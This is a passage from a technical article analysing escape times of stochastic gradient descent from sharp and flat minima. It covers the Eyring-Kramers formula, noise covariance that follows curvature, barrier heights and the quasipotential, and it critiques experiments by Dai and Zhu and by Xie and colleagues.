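A larger batch lengthens both waits by the same factor. The formula can therefore explain why SGD stays in a sharp minimum it has already entered, but not why large batches would favour sharp minima over flat ones. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses the formula only to argue that a valley whose barrier is high compared with the noise can hold SGD for an extremely long time, whatever the valley's shape.

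One reply is that training runs have a finite length. If the batch size is between about 158 and 208, a run of 180 epochs is longer than the mean stay in the sharp minimum and shorter than the mean stay in the flat one. Runs with smaller batches tend to leave both minima, and runs with larger batches tend to leave neither. Raising the batch size from 180 to 1,000 would then turn a run that leaves only sharp minima into one that stays in the first minimum it reaches. This is close to what Dai and Zhu had in mind, but it works only if training usually reaches a sharp minimum first. That is consistent with an experiment by Keskar and colleagues, in which runs that switched to large batches early in training ended in sharp minima. The escape-time formula doesn't explain why training would reach a sharp minimum first.

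Another reply is that the barriers may differ. The ratio then gains a factor e^(ΔH/ε), which does depend on batch size, where ΔH is the barrier of the sharp minimum minus that of the flat one. Large batches can favour sharp minima only if the sharp ones have higher barriers. With barriers of 0.025 for the sharp minimum and 0.02 for the flat one, the mean stay in the sharp minimum is 0.36 times that in the flat one at M = 128, and 1.3 times at M = 256. If the sharp minimum has the lower barrier, larger batches favour the flat one even more. Dai and Zhu did not measure barriers, so their work does not show which case is typical.

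Degenerate minima also make the ratio depend on batch size, but in the wrong direction. Wang and Zhu describe a minimum by how the volume of the region with loss less than s above it shrinks as s goes to zero. For an ordinary minimum the volume is proportional to s^(d/2). For a degenerate one it is proportional to s^λ with λ smaller than d/2, sometimes with a logarithmic factor. They proved that the mean escape time is then proportional to

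ε^(λ − d/2) · e^(H/ε),

again apart from a logarithm. If the barriers are equal and the flat minimum has the smaller λ, doubling the batch size divides the ratio of the sharp wait to the flat wait by 2 to the power of the difference in λ. Larger batches would thus strengthen the preference for flat minima.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, dropped the assumption of isotropic noise instead. They derived the same formula for isotropic noise and concluded that such noise favours flat minima "only polynomially". When the noise follows the curvature, the curvature at the minimum appears in the exponent of their formula.

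They also measured escape times under isotropic noise, which Dai and Zhu had not done. They ran gradient descent with added white noise on a standard test function and a small neural network, repeating each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate fell in proportion to 1/ε, as the formula predicts.

Their test of sharpness is less informative. They multiplied every parameter by √k inside the loss function, which multiplies every curvature by k, and found that the escape rate rose in proportion to k. But this rescaling leaves the ratio of the determinants unchanged and is equivalent to running the same diffusion k times as fast, so the rate has to rise in proportion to k whether or not the Eyring-Kramers formula is right.

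### Finite time and the long run

Dai and Zhu distinguished two regimes. In the "finite-time" regime a run has limited length, and the escape time describes what happens. In the "asymptotic" regime t goes to infinity, and the stationary distribution does. With constant β, its density is proportional to e^(−L/ε). For two minima with equal loss, they gave the ratio of the probability of ending near x to that of ending near y as

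√( det ∇²L(y) / det ∇²L(x) ).

SGD would thus end more often in the flatter minimum, whatever the batch size, though a larger batch would take longer to get there.

As written, the equation concerns balls around x and y whose radius shrinks to zero. The ratio is then 1, because the density has the same value at both minima. The determinants appear only if we use the probability of each whole valley, which is proportional to one over the square root of the Hessian determinant at its minimum.

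In 2021 Dai and Zhu added that the Eyring-Kramers formula "fails when t → ∞". But the mean escape time does not depend on t, and the formula can be applied in both directions. The way from x to y and the way back lead over the same saddle. If the two losses are equal, the barriers are equal too, and dividing one mean time by the other leaves

(mean time from x to y) / (mean time from y to x) = √( det ∇²L(y) / det ∇²L(x) ).

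As the diffusion continues, it stays in the valley of x for a while, crosses to y, stays there, and crosses back. Over many crossings, the share of time in each valley is proportional to the mean stay there, so the ratio of the two shares equals the stationary ratio above. Xie and colleagues state as a general proposition that the stationary probability of a valley is its mean escape time divided by the sum of the mean escape times of all the valleys.

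The agreement follows from the form of the formula, which divides the mass of the starting well by a capacity. The capacity is the same from x to y as from y to x, a symmetry that Wang and Zhu use in their proof. It therefore cancels in the ratio of the escape times, leaving the ratio of the two masses. If the losses differ, both ratios gain the same factor, e^((L(y) − L(x))/ε). The Eyring-Kramers formula remains valid in the long run, but a single first crossing no longer fully describes the diffusion, which has by then crossed many times.

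The two mean escape times also determine how fast the shares settle. When only two valleys matter, the deviation from the stationary shares decays at a rate equal to the sum of the inverses of these times. In the example with determinants a hundredfold apart, the sharp valley ends with 9% of the probability and the flat one with 91% at either batch size, but the deviation shrinks by a factor of e in about 4 epochs with batches of 128 and about 1,400 with batches of 256.

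Dai and Zhu bounded the speed of convergence by a term that decays roughly like e^(−Cεt), where C is the Poincaré constant, which is small when probability passes slowly between parts of the surface. A large C in this bound means fast convergence, which contradicts their claim that convergence takes exponentially long because C grows like e^d, where d is the number of parameters. Convergence is slow because C depends on the noise and, with a barrier of height H between the valleys, Cε is about as small as the inverse escape times, which shrink like e^(−H/ε).

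Jastrzębski and colleagues had earlier explained the behaviour of SGD by its stationary distribution. Dai and Zhu objected that, for minima of equal loss, the stationary ratio does not depend on the batch size and so cannot explain why large batches end in sharp minima. The link between escape times and the stationary distribution also weakens this objection, because the ratio of the escape times is the same expression and is therefore just as independent of the batch size, even though the escape times themselves depend on it.

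### The experiments of 2018 and 2021

In the 2018 MNIST experiment used earlier to convert epochs into diffusion time, Dai and Zhu trained four-layer networks ten times with each of the three pairs of learning rate γ and batch size M. They tracked the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The two pairs with the same ratio γ/M gave very similar norms throughout, while the norm fell more slowly for the pair with the smallest ratio. They interpreted this as SGD moving to flatter minima, and sooner when the noise is stronger.

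They measured no escape times and did not check whether any run crossed from one minimum to another. They also did not measure sharpness as they define it, because computing the determinant took too much computation. The norm and the determinant can rank minima differently. A minimum with curvatures 10 and 0.1 has a norm of about 10 and a determinant of 1, whereas one with curvatures 5 and 5 has a norm of about 7 and a determinant of 25. The first minimum is therefore sharper by the norm but flatter by the determinant.

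Batch normalization could explain the falling norm without any escape. The loss does not change when all the weights w of a normalized layer grow by the same factor, so the batch gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, each step adds γ²|g|² to |w|². Near a minimum, |g|² is mostly noise and proportional to 1/M, and an epoch has N/M steps, so the growth per epoch is proportional to (γ/M)². The curvatures with respect to these weights shrink like 1/|w|². Without a penalty on the weights' size, runs with equal γ/M would have similar norms, and the norm would fall faster at a larger ratio, even if SGD never left its first valley.

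The run with the smallest ratio had the higher training loss, but its test loss was lower after about 100 epochs. Dai and Zhu attributed this to an extra drift along the gradient of γβ/(2M), which they thought pulls SGD away from the minimum of L when γ/M is large. This drift vanishes if β is constant, as their results on the stationary distribution assume. Even if β varies, the mean displacement in one step of SGD is −γ∇L.

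In larger experiments in 2021, Dai and Zhu added two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, used four pairs of learning rate and batch size, and averaged 100 runs of 100 epochs for each. At the same learning rate, the larger batch again ended with the larger Hessian norm, and pairs with equal γ/M again followed similar curves. Dai and Zhu list no batch normalization for the convolutional networks, so the growth of normalized weights cannot fully explain these results.

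One of their comparisons gives a rough check of the exponential. At γ = 0.2, the deeper convolutional network reached a given norm after about 4,000 steps with batches of 256 and about 10,000 steps with batches of 512. If these steps were spent waiting for a single escape, doubling the batch size would multiply their number by e^(H/ε), where ε is the value for the smaller batch. The observed factor of 2.5 would then put H/ε at about 0.9 for the smaller batch and 1.8 for the larger. Both values are far below 5, so if these runs crossed any barriers, the barriers were too low for the Eyring-Kramers formula to apply.

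Dai and Zhu also tested SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction ξ of the previous step to each new one. In their analysis, its stationary distribution has noise strength ε/(1 − ξ), so raising ξ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the noise ten times as strong. With the higher ξ, the MNIST network and the shallower convolutional network ended in flatter minima, but the deeper convolutional network ended in sharper ones. If stronger noise led to flatter minima by speeding up escapes, all three networks should have ended in flatter minima.

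## Noise strength when the noise follows the curvature

Dai and Zhu's estimate uses a single noise strength ε, so it requires batch gradients to vary equally in every direction. In trained networks, the gradients vary most in the directions where the loss curves most. The noise is therefore stronger at a sharp minimum than at a flat one, and the minimum's curvature moves from the prefactor of the escape-time formula into the exponent.

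### Why the noise tends to follow the curvature

Suppose a network assigns a probability q to each possible label, and its loss on an example is −log q for the correct label. This is the cross-entropy loss. Its second derivative is

∇²(−log q) = (∇log q)(∇log q)ᵀ − ∇²q/q.

Averaging both sides over the examples at a minimum turns the left side into the Hessian. The first term on the right becomes the covariance σσᵀ, because the mean gradient is zero there. If labels occur with exactly the probabilities that the network gives them, the last term vanishes and σσᵀ = ∇²L, because the term's average is then the second derivative of the sum of all the label probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

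A biased coin is the simplest example. The model gives heads the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient for one toss is p − 1 for heads and p for tails, and the second derivative is p(1 − p) for either. At the minimum, p equals the observed share of heads, so the variance of the gradient is also p(1 − p). With 30% heads, the variance and the second derivative are both 0.21.

*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied this identity to escape from minima, and Xie and colleagues built their theory on it.

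The squared loss leads to a similar law by another route. If r is the error of the output f on one example, the loss ½r² has gradient r∇f and second derivative ∇f∇fᵀ + r∇²f. When the size of the errors is unrelated to ∇f and the term r∇²f is negligible, the covariance is the mean of r² times the Hessian, or

σσᵀ ≈ 2L ∇²L.

*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) derived this law near a minimum, and *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derived the same expression for minima with non-zero loss. The factor 2L makes the noise grow with the loss, which also changes how the escape time depends on the barrier. For nonlinear regression on a fixed data set, *TPV* (2025) derived the weaker result that the total variance over all directions is proportional to the total curvature.

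### Where the proportionality fails

Doubling the loss function doubles every curvature but quadruples the covariance of the gradients. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that σσᵀ = ∇²L therefore cannot be a general law. If the two matrices are proportional, the constant of proportionality has the units of a loss.

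They also object to the argument for cross-entropy. Training labels are fixed, so the network's probabilities match them only if every correct label gets probability 1, which would take infinite weights. Suppose a two-class network gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. The squared gradient with respect to the output is then 0.01² = 0.0001, and the second derivative is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The noise may still follow the curvature, but it is 99 times weaker than the identity implies. That factor would multiply the exponent in an escape time.

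The gradient covariance may also not be proportional to the Hessian. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, give the example of estimating the mean of data points by minimizing the average squared distance to them. The Hessian is the identity matrix for any data, while the gradient covariance is the covariance of the data, which can have any shape. This mismatch does not go away with more data. In linear regression with several outputs, the two matrices are proportional if the label noise is equally strong and independent in each output.

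Unequal label noise can reverse SGD's preference for flat solutions. In the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), SGD reaches the flattest solution only if the label noise is isotropic, and the solution becomes sharper as the noise becomes more unequal.

### Measurements in trained networks

Xie and colleagues compared the noise covariance with the Hessian entry by entry for a fully connected network trained on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999. On the Avila data set, the covariance was 1.004 times the Hessian. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) reports that the two are approximately proportional even at a random initialization, far from any minimum.

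Zhang and colleagues trained some networks with cross-entropy until they classified every training example correctly, and others with squared loss until they reached over 95% accuracy. They then measured the noise variance along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Within a layer, the variance scaled as λᵖ, where λ is the curvature. The table gives the range of p across tasks with 3, 6 and 10 classes, with each value averaged over four runs.

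| Data | Network | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

The linear law, p = 1, thus fits squared loss well and cross-entropy less well, although the classical argument was made for cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference through the Hessians of single examples. The overall Hessian is the average of these Hessians, whereas the covariance is roughly proportional to the average of their squares, so examples with large curvature contribute more to the covariance than to the Hessian. Under cross-entropy, these examples also align most closely with the steep directions of the overall loss. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest curvature of each such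 example with the mean, p fell towards 1.

The eigenvectors of the noise covariance and the Hessian agree only approximately. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different Hessian directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. Each measurement covered only one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights. The exponent differed between layers, so a whole network may not follow a single power law.

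Noise also tends to follow curvature in models other than classifiers. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives and measures a positive correlation between the two in diffusion models, which are generative networks unrelated to the diffusion process used to approximate SGD.

### The spread of SGD in a quadratic well

Near a minimum, each direction can be treated separately if the covariance and the Hessian share eigenvectors. Let X be the displacement along a direction of curvature λ, and let v be the variance of a single example's gradient along it. Then

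dX = −λX dt + √(γv/M) dW.

The pull reduces the mean of X² at the rate 2λ times that mean, and the noise raises it at the rate γv/M. The two balance when

mean of X² = γv/(2Mλ).

Isotropic noise has v = β, which gives ε/λ. The spread is narrow in steep directions, and its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the Hessian determinant. If the covariance equals the Hessian, v = λ and the curvature cancels. The stationary covariance of X is then

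(γ/2M) I.

With γ = 0.1 and M = 128, the standard deviation is 0.02 in every direction. Isotropic noise with β = 1 would give 0.01 along a curvature of 4 and 0.1 along a curvature of 0.04. (For SGD's finite steps, Thomas and colleagues derived an exact equation that replaces the 2 with 2 − γλ.)

The determinant at x enters the Eyring-Kramers formula through the mass of the well. When the noise strength v is proportional to the curvature λ, a narrow well has as much mass as a wide one, so the determinant drops out. Under a steeper law, v ∝ λᵖ with p > 1, the mean of X² is proportional to λ^(p−1). For p = 1.5, it is twice as large along a curvature of 4 as along a curvature of 1, so SGD typically moves farther from the minimum in the sharper direction.

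### Zhu and colleagues on the shape of the noise

Zhu and colleagues asked which shape of noise drives SGD out of a minimum fastest when the total variance is fixed. They measured "escaping efficiency" by the expected rise in loss a short time t after a start at the minimum, which is approximately

(γt/2M) Tr(∇²L σσᵀ),

where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is large when the noise is strong in steep directions. Take 100 directions, one with curvature 1 and the others with curvature 0.01. Noise proportional to the curvature raises the loss about 25 times as fast as isotropic noise of the same total variance, which spends 99% of that variance on directions that are almost flat.

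This quantity is not an escape rate. Zhu and colleagues connect it to escape through Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large rise in loss from above, so a greater efficiency does not guarantee a greater chance of escape. The advantage also disappears with time. Once every direction has settled, the mean rise in loss is

(γ/4M) Tr(σσᵀ),

which is the same for any two noises of equal total variance.

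Their experiments are more persuasive. They built a surface with a sharp and a flat minimum and ran 100 trials of 500 steps, starting from the sharp one. Trials with noise along the steepest direction reached the flat minimum most often, and trials with any of the Hessian-aligned noises reached it much more often than those with isotropic noise.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a network of 11,330 parameters on 1,200 clothing images from FashionMNIST, 200 of them with random labels. Full gradient descent reached a sharp minimum after 3,000 steps, and they continued from there with different kinds of noise. SGD with batches of 20 moved to flatter regions with better test accuracy, as did gradient descent with artificial noise shaped like the leading 20 directions of either the covariance or the Hessian. Isotropic noise did not leave the minimum, whether they matched its total variance to that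 of SGD or tuned it for the best result. Hu and colleagues also found that isotropic noise does not make up for a larger batch. But Zhu and colleagues inferred the escapes from falling sharpness and did not locate a barrier or measure how long it took to cross one.

Training also failed to escape the minimum when the noise kept the correct variance for each parameter but dropped the correlations between parameters. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 1.000 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10 between the diagonals of the SGD noise covariance and the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian when the network's predicted probabilities are correct. These figures support only limited conclusions, because the diagonals leave out the correlations and cosine similarity ignores scale.

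### The density diffusion theory

Xie and colleagues turned this idea into an escape time. They call their account a density diffusion theory because it follows the probability density of the parameters. Besides the proportional covariance, it makes these assumptions:

- Near the minimum and the saddle, the loss is equal to its second-order expansion.
- Within the valley, the density has already settled into its stationary form, although probability leaks out over the saddle.
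- The noise is weak compared with the barrier.
- A single most probable path leads out, and it runs along an eigenvector of the Hessian.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy in nearly flat directions. In a direction with curvature λ, the pull towards the bottom takes about 1/λ units of diffusion time to act, which is 10,000 units for a curvature of 0.0001. Dai and Zhu's longest MNIST runs lasted 8,438 units. Xie and colleagues argue that such directions hardly matter, because the noise in them is also nearly zero.

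For isotropic noise, the theory reproduces the Eyring-Kramers formula. For noise that follows the curvature, Xie and colleagues again divide the probability in the valley by the probability that flows out per unit of time, but with different noise strengths at the two ends of the path. Let λₑ(x) be the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction. The noise strength in that direction is γλₑ(x)/(2M) near x and γ|λ₁(z)|/(2M) near z. They use the value at x for the first part of the climb, up to a fraction s of the barrier, and the value at z for the rest. Dividing each part of the climb by its own noise strength and adding the results gives the exponent. The determinants cancel because the spread no longer depends on curvature. What remains is a mean escape time of

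(2π/|λ₁(z)|) · exp[ (2MH/γ) · ( s/λₑ(x) + (1 − s)/|λ₁(z)| ) ].

This is the source of the claim that SGD favours flat minima exponentially. With isotropic noise, SGD favours them only polynomially, because the curvature at x then enters the formula through the square root of a determinant. "Flat" here also refers only to the curvature along the escape direction. If the barriers and saddles are alike, SGD takes longer to leave a minimum with curvature 1 in that direction and 100 in all others than one with curvature 4 in that direction and 0.01 in all others.

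### Two minima with curvatures 1 and 4

Consider two minima with one parameter, a flat one with curvature 1 and a sharp one with curvature 4. Both have a barrier of 0.005 and a saddle with curvature −1. Let γ = 0.1, s = ½ and, for the isotropic case, β = 1, so that both kinds of noise are equally strong at the flat minimum. The mean escape times in steps are:

| M | Noise | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum | Ratio |
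|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Isotropic | 11.4 million | 22.8 million | 2 |
| 128 | Follows the curvature | 187,000 | 22.8 million | 122 |
| 256 | Isotropic | 4.1 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 2 |
| 256 | Follows the curvature | 558 million | 8.2 trillion | 14,800 |

If the variance instead grows like λ^1.5, which is towards the upper end of what Zhang and colleagues measured for cross-entropy, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 190 at M = 128. This departure from the linear law would strengthen the preference.

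The exponential preference for flat minima depends more on the assumption of equal barriers. Suppose instead that both valleys are roughly parabolic and equally wide, with their edges at a distance r from the minimum. The barrier H is then about ½λr², so the sharper valley is also deeper. H/λₑ(x) is about r²/2 for both valleys, so the curvature at the minimum cancels from this term of the exponent. If the saddles are alike, the other term is larger for the deeper valley, and SGD stays longer in the sharp minimum. The exponential preference therefore applies to minima of equal depth, and the theory does not predict that sharp and flat minima in a real network have equal barriers.

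### The escape experiments

Xie and colleagues timed escapes under SGD on the ten-dimensional Styblinski-Tang function, a test function with known saddles. They also timed escapes in fully connected networks with ten neurons per hidden layer, trained on Avila and three other tabular data sets, and in logistic regression and deeper networks trained on artificial data. They repeated each escape 100 times, which gives each rate a 95% confidence interval of about ±20%. The escapes took between 50 and 100,000 steps. The logarithm of the escape rate was close to linear in the batch size, in 1/γ and in 1/k, where k multiplies every curvature. On the test function, the correlations exceeded 0.99.

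Varying k repeats the test of the learning rate, so the dependence on k is not direct evidence for a curvature in the exponent. The experiments change the curvature by the same rescaling as the tests with isotropic noise. For SGD, this rescaling is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by k, whatever the shape of the noise. The experiments therefore support an exponent proportional to M/γ, which isotropic noise also gives. A sharper test would compare minima with equal barriers but different curvatures along the escape direction.

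In the four tabular tasks, moreover, an escape did not require a saddle. Xie and colleagues counted a run as escaped when any parameter had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. Leaving a plain parabolic bowl by moving a distance r in one direction already takes a time whose exponent is

½λr² / (γλ/2M) = Mr²/γ.

This is linear in M and in 1/γ. It is also linear in 1/k, because the box shrank along with the surface. A bowl with no second minimum could produce the same straight lines.

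They also tested curvature and learning rate on these tasks with a batch size of 1, although they had found batch noise to be approximately Gaussian for batches larger than 16. They had to tune the settings separately for each pretrained network. The experiments on the test function avoid the problem of the box, because those runs ended at the known edge of the valley.

### The path and the saddle

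The path parameter s is the least certain part of the formula. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the theory gives no way to determine it. In the example with M = 128, the ratio of the two escape times is e^(9.6s), which is 2.6 for s = 0.1, only slightly more than under isotropic noise, but about 5,700 for s = 0.9.

The noise also cannot stay proportional to the curvature along the whole escape path. In one dimension, the curvature is positive at the minimum and negative at the saddle, so it must pass through zero in between, and proportional noise would vanish there. In the quartic double well, this happens at u = −0.577, after 44% of the climb, where the slope is steepest. A particle could never cross this point, because the gradient would pull it back with no noise to oppose it. The same holds in many dimensions if the escape direction stays an eigenvector of the Hessian throughout,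 as Xie and colleagues assume. Real batch noise does not vanish at such a point because the gradients of single examples still differ. The parameter s stands in for whatever the noise does where the proportional law fails.

At the saddle, the law cannot hold as it stands, since a variance cannot be negative. Xie and colleagues replace each eigenvalue of the Hessian with its absolute value, which they present as an obvious generalization. But neither derivation supports this in the direction of negative curvature, which is the one that matters. In both, the Hessian is a sum of squared gradients, which cannot curve downwards, plus a neglected remainder. The negative curvature at a saddle comes entirely from that remainder. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) also warns that the law is not equally justified at all critical points, and adds that the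 Hessian generally has negative eigenvalues even close to a global minimum.

The measurements do not settle the matter either. Xie and colleagues and *Adaptive Inertia* compared the matrices at random initializations, where negative curvatures occur, but their plots along the Hessian's eigenvectors include only entries between 0.0001 and 0.5, which excludes the negative curvatures.

Other researchers dispute the exponential form. The overview *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents this form alongside two alternatives, a power-law escape rate for noise that grows with the loss and a theory in which SGD escapes by single large jumps.

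### Batch size and the preference for flat minima

With isotropic noise and equal barriers, the batch size cancelled from the ratio of the two escape times. When the noise follows the curvature, it no longer cancels, and its effect contradicts the usual account, in which large batches favour sharp minima. In the example, doubling the batch size raises the ratio from 122 to 14,800, so over a long enough run the larger batch favours the flat minimum more strongly.

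For a run of limited length, noise that follows the curvature does support Dai and Zhu's argument. SGD would typically leave the sharp minimum and stay in the flat one if the run is longer than the mean stay in the sharp minimum and shorter than the mean stay in the flat one. With the same two minima, a run of 180 epochs on 60,000 examples meets this condition under isotropic noise only for batch sizes between about 77 and 83. When the noise follows the curvature, the range extends from 77 to 117.

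Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the same reversal for two valleys of equal depth. On a fixed surface, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. Yet their networks ended in flatter regions when the noise was stronger. They explained this with a model in which the surface changes during training. The barrier between the valleys rises, and both valleys become flatter, which also weakens the noise. Crossings eventually stop, and SGD stays in whichever valley it occupies at that point. Stronger noise delays this freezing until the flat valley has a larger advantage, which outweighs the weaker preference at any one stage.

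To look for freezing in real training, they interrupted SGD runs on MNIST at different times and continued each with full-batch gradient descent, which descends into the current valley without noise. Continuations from later points ended in flatter regions with lower test loss, up to a time after which all of them misclassified nearly the same test images. They took this as the freezing time. Across learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting, both the freezing time, in units of diffusion time, and the final flatness increased with γ/M.

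Yang and colleagues identified valleys by the errors of the resulting classifiers and did not measure barriers along SGD's route, so the experiment supports the order of events more than the escape rates. Their explanation depends less on the exact covariance law than Xie and colleagues' does, since simulations gave the same qualitative result for any noise that increases with curvature. The explanation also implies that the escape-time formula should use the barrier and curvatures at the time of freezing, because the choice between valleys depends on those values, and by the end of training SGD has already stopped leaving its valley.

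## Barrier height: which pass, measured in what units

The escape-time estimate depends most on the barrier height H. So far, H has been the loss at one saddle minus the loss at x. But a network's loss surface has many saddles, and when the noise is not isotropic, a difference in loss may be the wrong quantity to put in the exponent.

### The lowest pass and its competitors

Bovier and colleagues write the rule for finding the relevant pass as

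L(z) = min over paths from x to y of (max of L along the path).

Mathematicians call this level the communication height. The best path may dip into other valleys on its way, but only its highest point counts.

If several passes z₁, …, z_k share this level, the mean escape time becomes

2π e^(H/ε) / ( √det ∇²L(x) · Σᵢ |λ₁(zᵢ)| / √|det ∇²L(zᵢ)| ).

When there are two alternative passes out of a minimum, their escape rates add. If the wait would be 21,000 steps through one pass alone and 42,000 through the other alone, it is 14,000 steps with both open. Two equal passes in a row, with a shallow valley between them, double the wait for a single pass. The 2004 theorem does not cover passes in a row, because it requires the set of unavoidable passes to be unique, and here every low path crosses both passes, so either one alone could serve as that set.

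When passes differ in height, the batch size can change which barrier belongs in the formula. As ε goes to zero, the lowest pass always dominates, but at the noise of a real run, more escapes can go through a higher pass if it is wide enough. Suppose the earlier example, with γ = 0.1 and β = 10, has a second pass that is 0.01 higher than the first and has a quarter of the curvature in ten of the directions across it. The lower curvature makes the second pass 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as wide. With batches of 128, ε is 1/256 and the extra height cuts the escape rate through the second pass by a factor of e^2.56, or 13, so that rate is still about 79 times the rate through the lower pass. With batches of 512, the extra height cuts the rate by a factor of 28,000, and the rate through the lower pass is 27 times the rate through the higher one.

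### Why the target must include every deeper minimum

The theorem's requirement that the target include every other minimum at least as low as x comes from the mass that the capacity divides. In that mass, each valley counts in proportion to h, the probability of reaching x before the target. Suppose a third minimum w lies behind x, so that SGD has to pass through the valley of x to get from w to y. If only y is in the target, h is close to 1 at w, and the mass of that valley counts in full. It is negligible if w is higher than x. If w lies lower by an amount D and has the same Hessian determinant, the mean time to reach y is

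(two-well time) · (1 + e^(D/ε)).

Even a third well at exactly the same level doubles the mean time to reach y. A deep well beyond y doesn't affect this mean, because the time is measured only until the process first reaches y.

The height of the pass between x and w does not appear in this result. With batches of 256 and a barrier of 0.02 towards y, the two-well formula gave 3.5 million steps. Let w lie 0.01 below x, and let all the passes have the same curvatures:

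| Pass to w, above x | Runs that visit w before y | Mean length of a stay in w | Mean time to reach y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 93% | 45 million steps | 592 million steps |
| 0.03 | 0.6% | 98 billion steps | 592 million steps |

With the low pass, nearly every run enters w, on average about 13 times before reaching y. With the high pass, only one run in 168 enters w, but it stays there so long that it raises the mean over all runs to the same value as with the low pass. The two-well formula then describes the other 167 runs fairly well but estimates the mean badly.

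In a neural network, swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons gives every minimum up to 10! (about 3.6 million) copies with the same loss. The condition on the target requires it to include all of them. The theorem therefore describes how long SGD takes to leave x for any minimum with equal or lower loss, whereas Dai and Zhu wanted the time to reach one particular neighbouring minimum.

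A barrier defined for the minimum x alone fits the theorem better. As the loss level rises, the valley around a minimum grows until it first merges with a valley that has a lower minimum. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, pair each minimum with the saddle where this merger happens. The loss at that saddle minus the loss at the minimum is the smallest climb needed to reach a point with lower loss.

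### The quasipotential

To see what replaces H when the noise is not isotropic, consider how unlikely a given climb is. In the standard diffusion, a displacement dφ during a short time dt has a probability density proportional to exp(−|dφ + ∇L dt|²/(4ε dt)), because the random part has variance 2ε dt in each coordinate. Multiplying over many short intervals gives a probability of roughly e^(−S/ε) that X stays close to a path φ, where

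S = ¼ ∫ |φ̇ + ∇L|² dt

is the action of the path and φ̇ its velocity. The quasipotential V(x, θ) is the smallest action of any path from x to θ, however long it takes.

For isotropic noise of constant strength the minimum is easy to find. Expanding the squares shows that

|φ̇ + ∇L|² = |φ̇ − ∇L|² + 4 φ̇·∇L,

and the last term integrates to four times the change in loss. Hence

S = L(θ) − L(x) + ¼ ∫ |φ̇ − ∇L|² dt.

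The integral cannot be negative, and it is zero when φ̇ = ∇L, that is, when the path is a gradient descent path run in reverse. The quasipotential at the saddle is therefore H. The descent on the other side adds nothing, because a path with φ̇ = −∇L has zero action.

SGD's noise has a direction-dependent covariance, so let εa(θ) = γσσᵀ/(2M), where the matrix a holds the shape of the noise. The action becomes

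S = ¼ ∫ (φ̇ + ∇L)ᵀ a⁻¹ (φ̇ + ∇L) dt,

and pushes in noisy directions are cheap. Suppose L is the sum of a function of u and a function of v, with one pass out of x along u at height 0.02 and another along v at height 0.03. If a is ½ along u and 2 along v, the quasipotential divides each climb by its own noise, which gives 0.04 and 0.015. For small ε, SGD leaves over the pass that is higher in loss. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) likewise derives that the noise covariance affects where SGD leaves a valley as well as how long it takes.

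The quasipotential V is hard to compute for a real network. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) describes the direct calculation for a general covariance as a difficult problem. It uses a simplified system with isotropic noise instead, for which V is again the height above the minimum.

### The prefactor for irreversible dynamics

With general noise, the diffusion no longer looks the same forwards and backwards in time. The drift then splits into two parts,

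−∇L = −a∇V + ℓ, with ℓ perpendicular to ∇V,

and ℓ carries the parameters sideways along the level surfaces of V. The likeliest way up follows a∇V + ℓ, so it is no longer the way down in reverse.

Bouchet and Reygner (2015), in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes*, derived the mean transition time for this case:

(2π/λ₊) · √( |det ∇²V(z)| / det ∇²V(x) ) · exp( ∫ F(ρₜ) dt ) · e^(V(x,z)/ε).

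Here λ₊ is the rate at which the noiseless motion runs away from the saddle. For SGD it is still |λ₁(z)|, since the drift is still −∇L. The quasipotential replaces the loss in the determinants and in the exponent. The new factor contains an integral along the likeliest escape path ρ of

F = div ℓ + A·∇V, where Aᵢ = Σⱼ ∂aᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ.

F measures how far the density e^(−V/ε) is from being stationary. For the standard diffusion, F is zero and the formula reduces to the classical one.

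Bouchet and Reygner derived the formula by computing how often the diffusion reaches a surface just short of the saddle and multiplying this by the chance that it then crosses. They assumed a single most likely path, a smooth quasipotential around it, and noise in every direction. Batch noise in a network with more parameters than training examples violates the last assumption.

### Noise that grows with the loss

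For the squared loss, Mori and colleagues found a case where the quasipotential has a simple form. The gradient covariance near a minimum is then about 2L∇²L, as explained earlier. They hold the Hessian at its value at x throughout the valley, so the noise does not vanish where the curvature changes sign. The diffusion is

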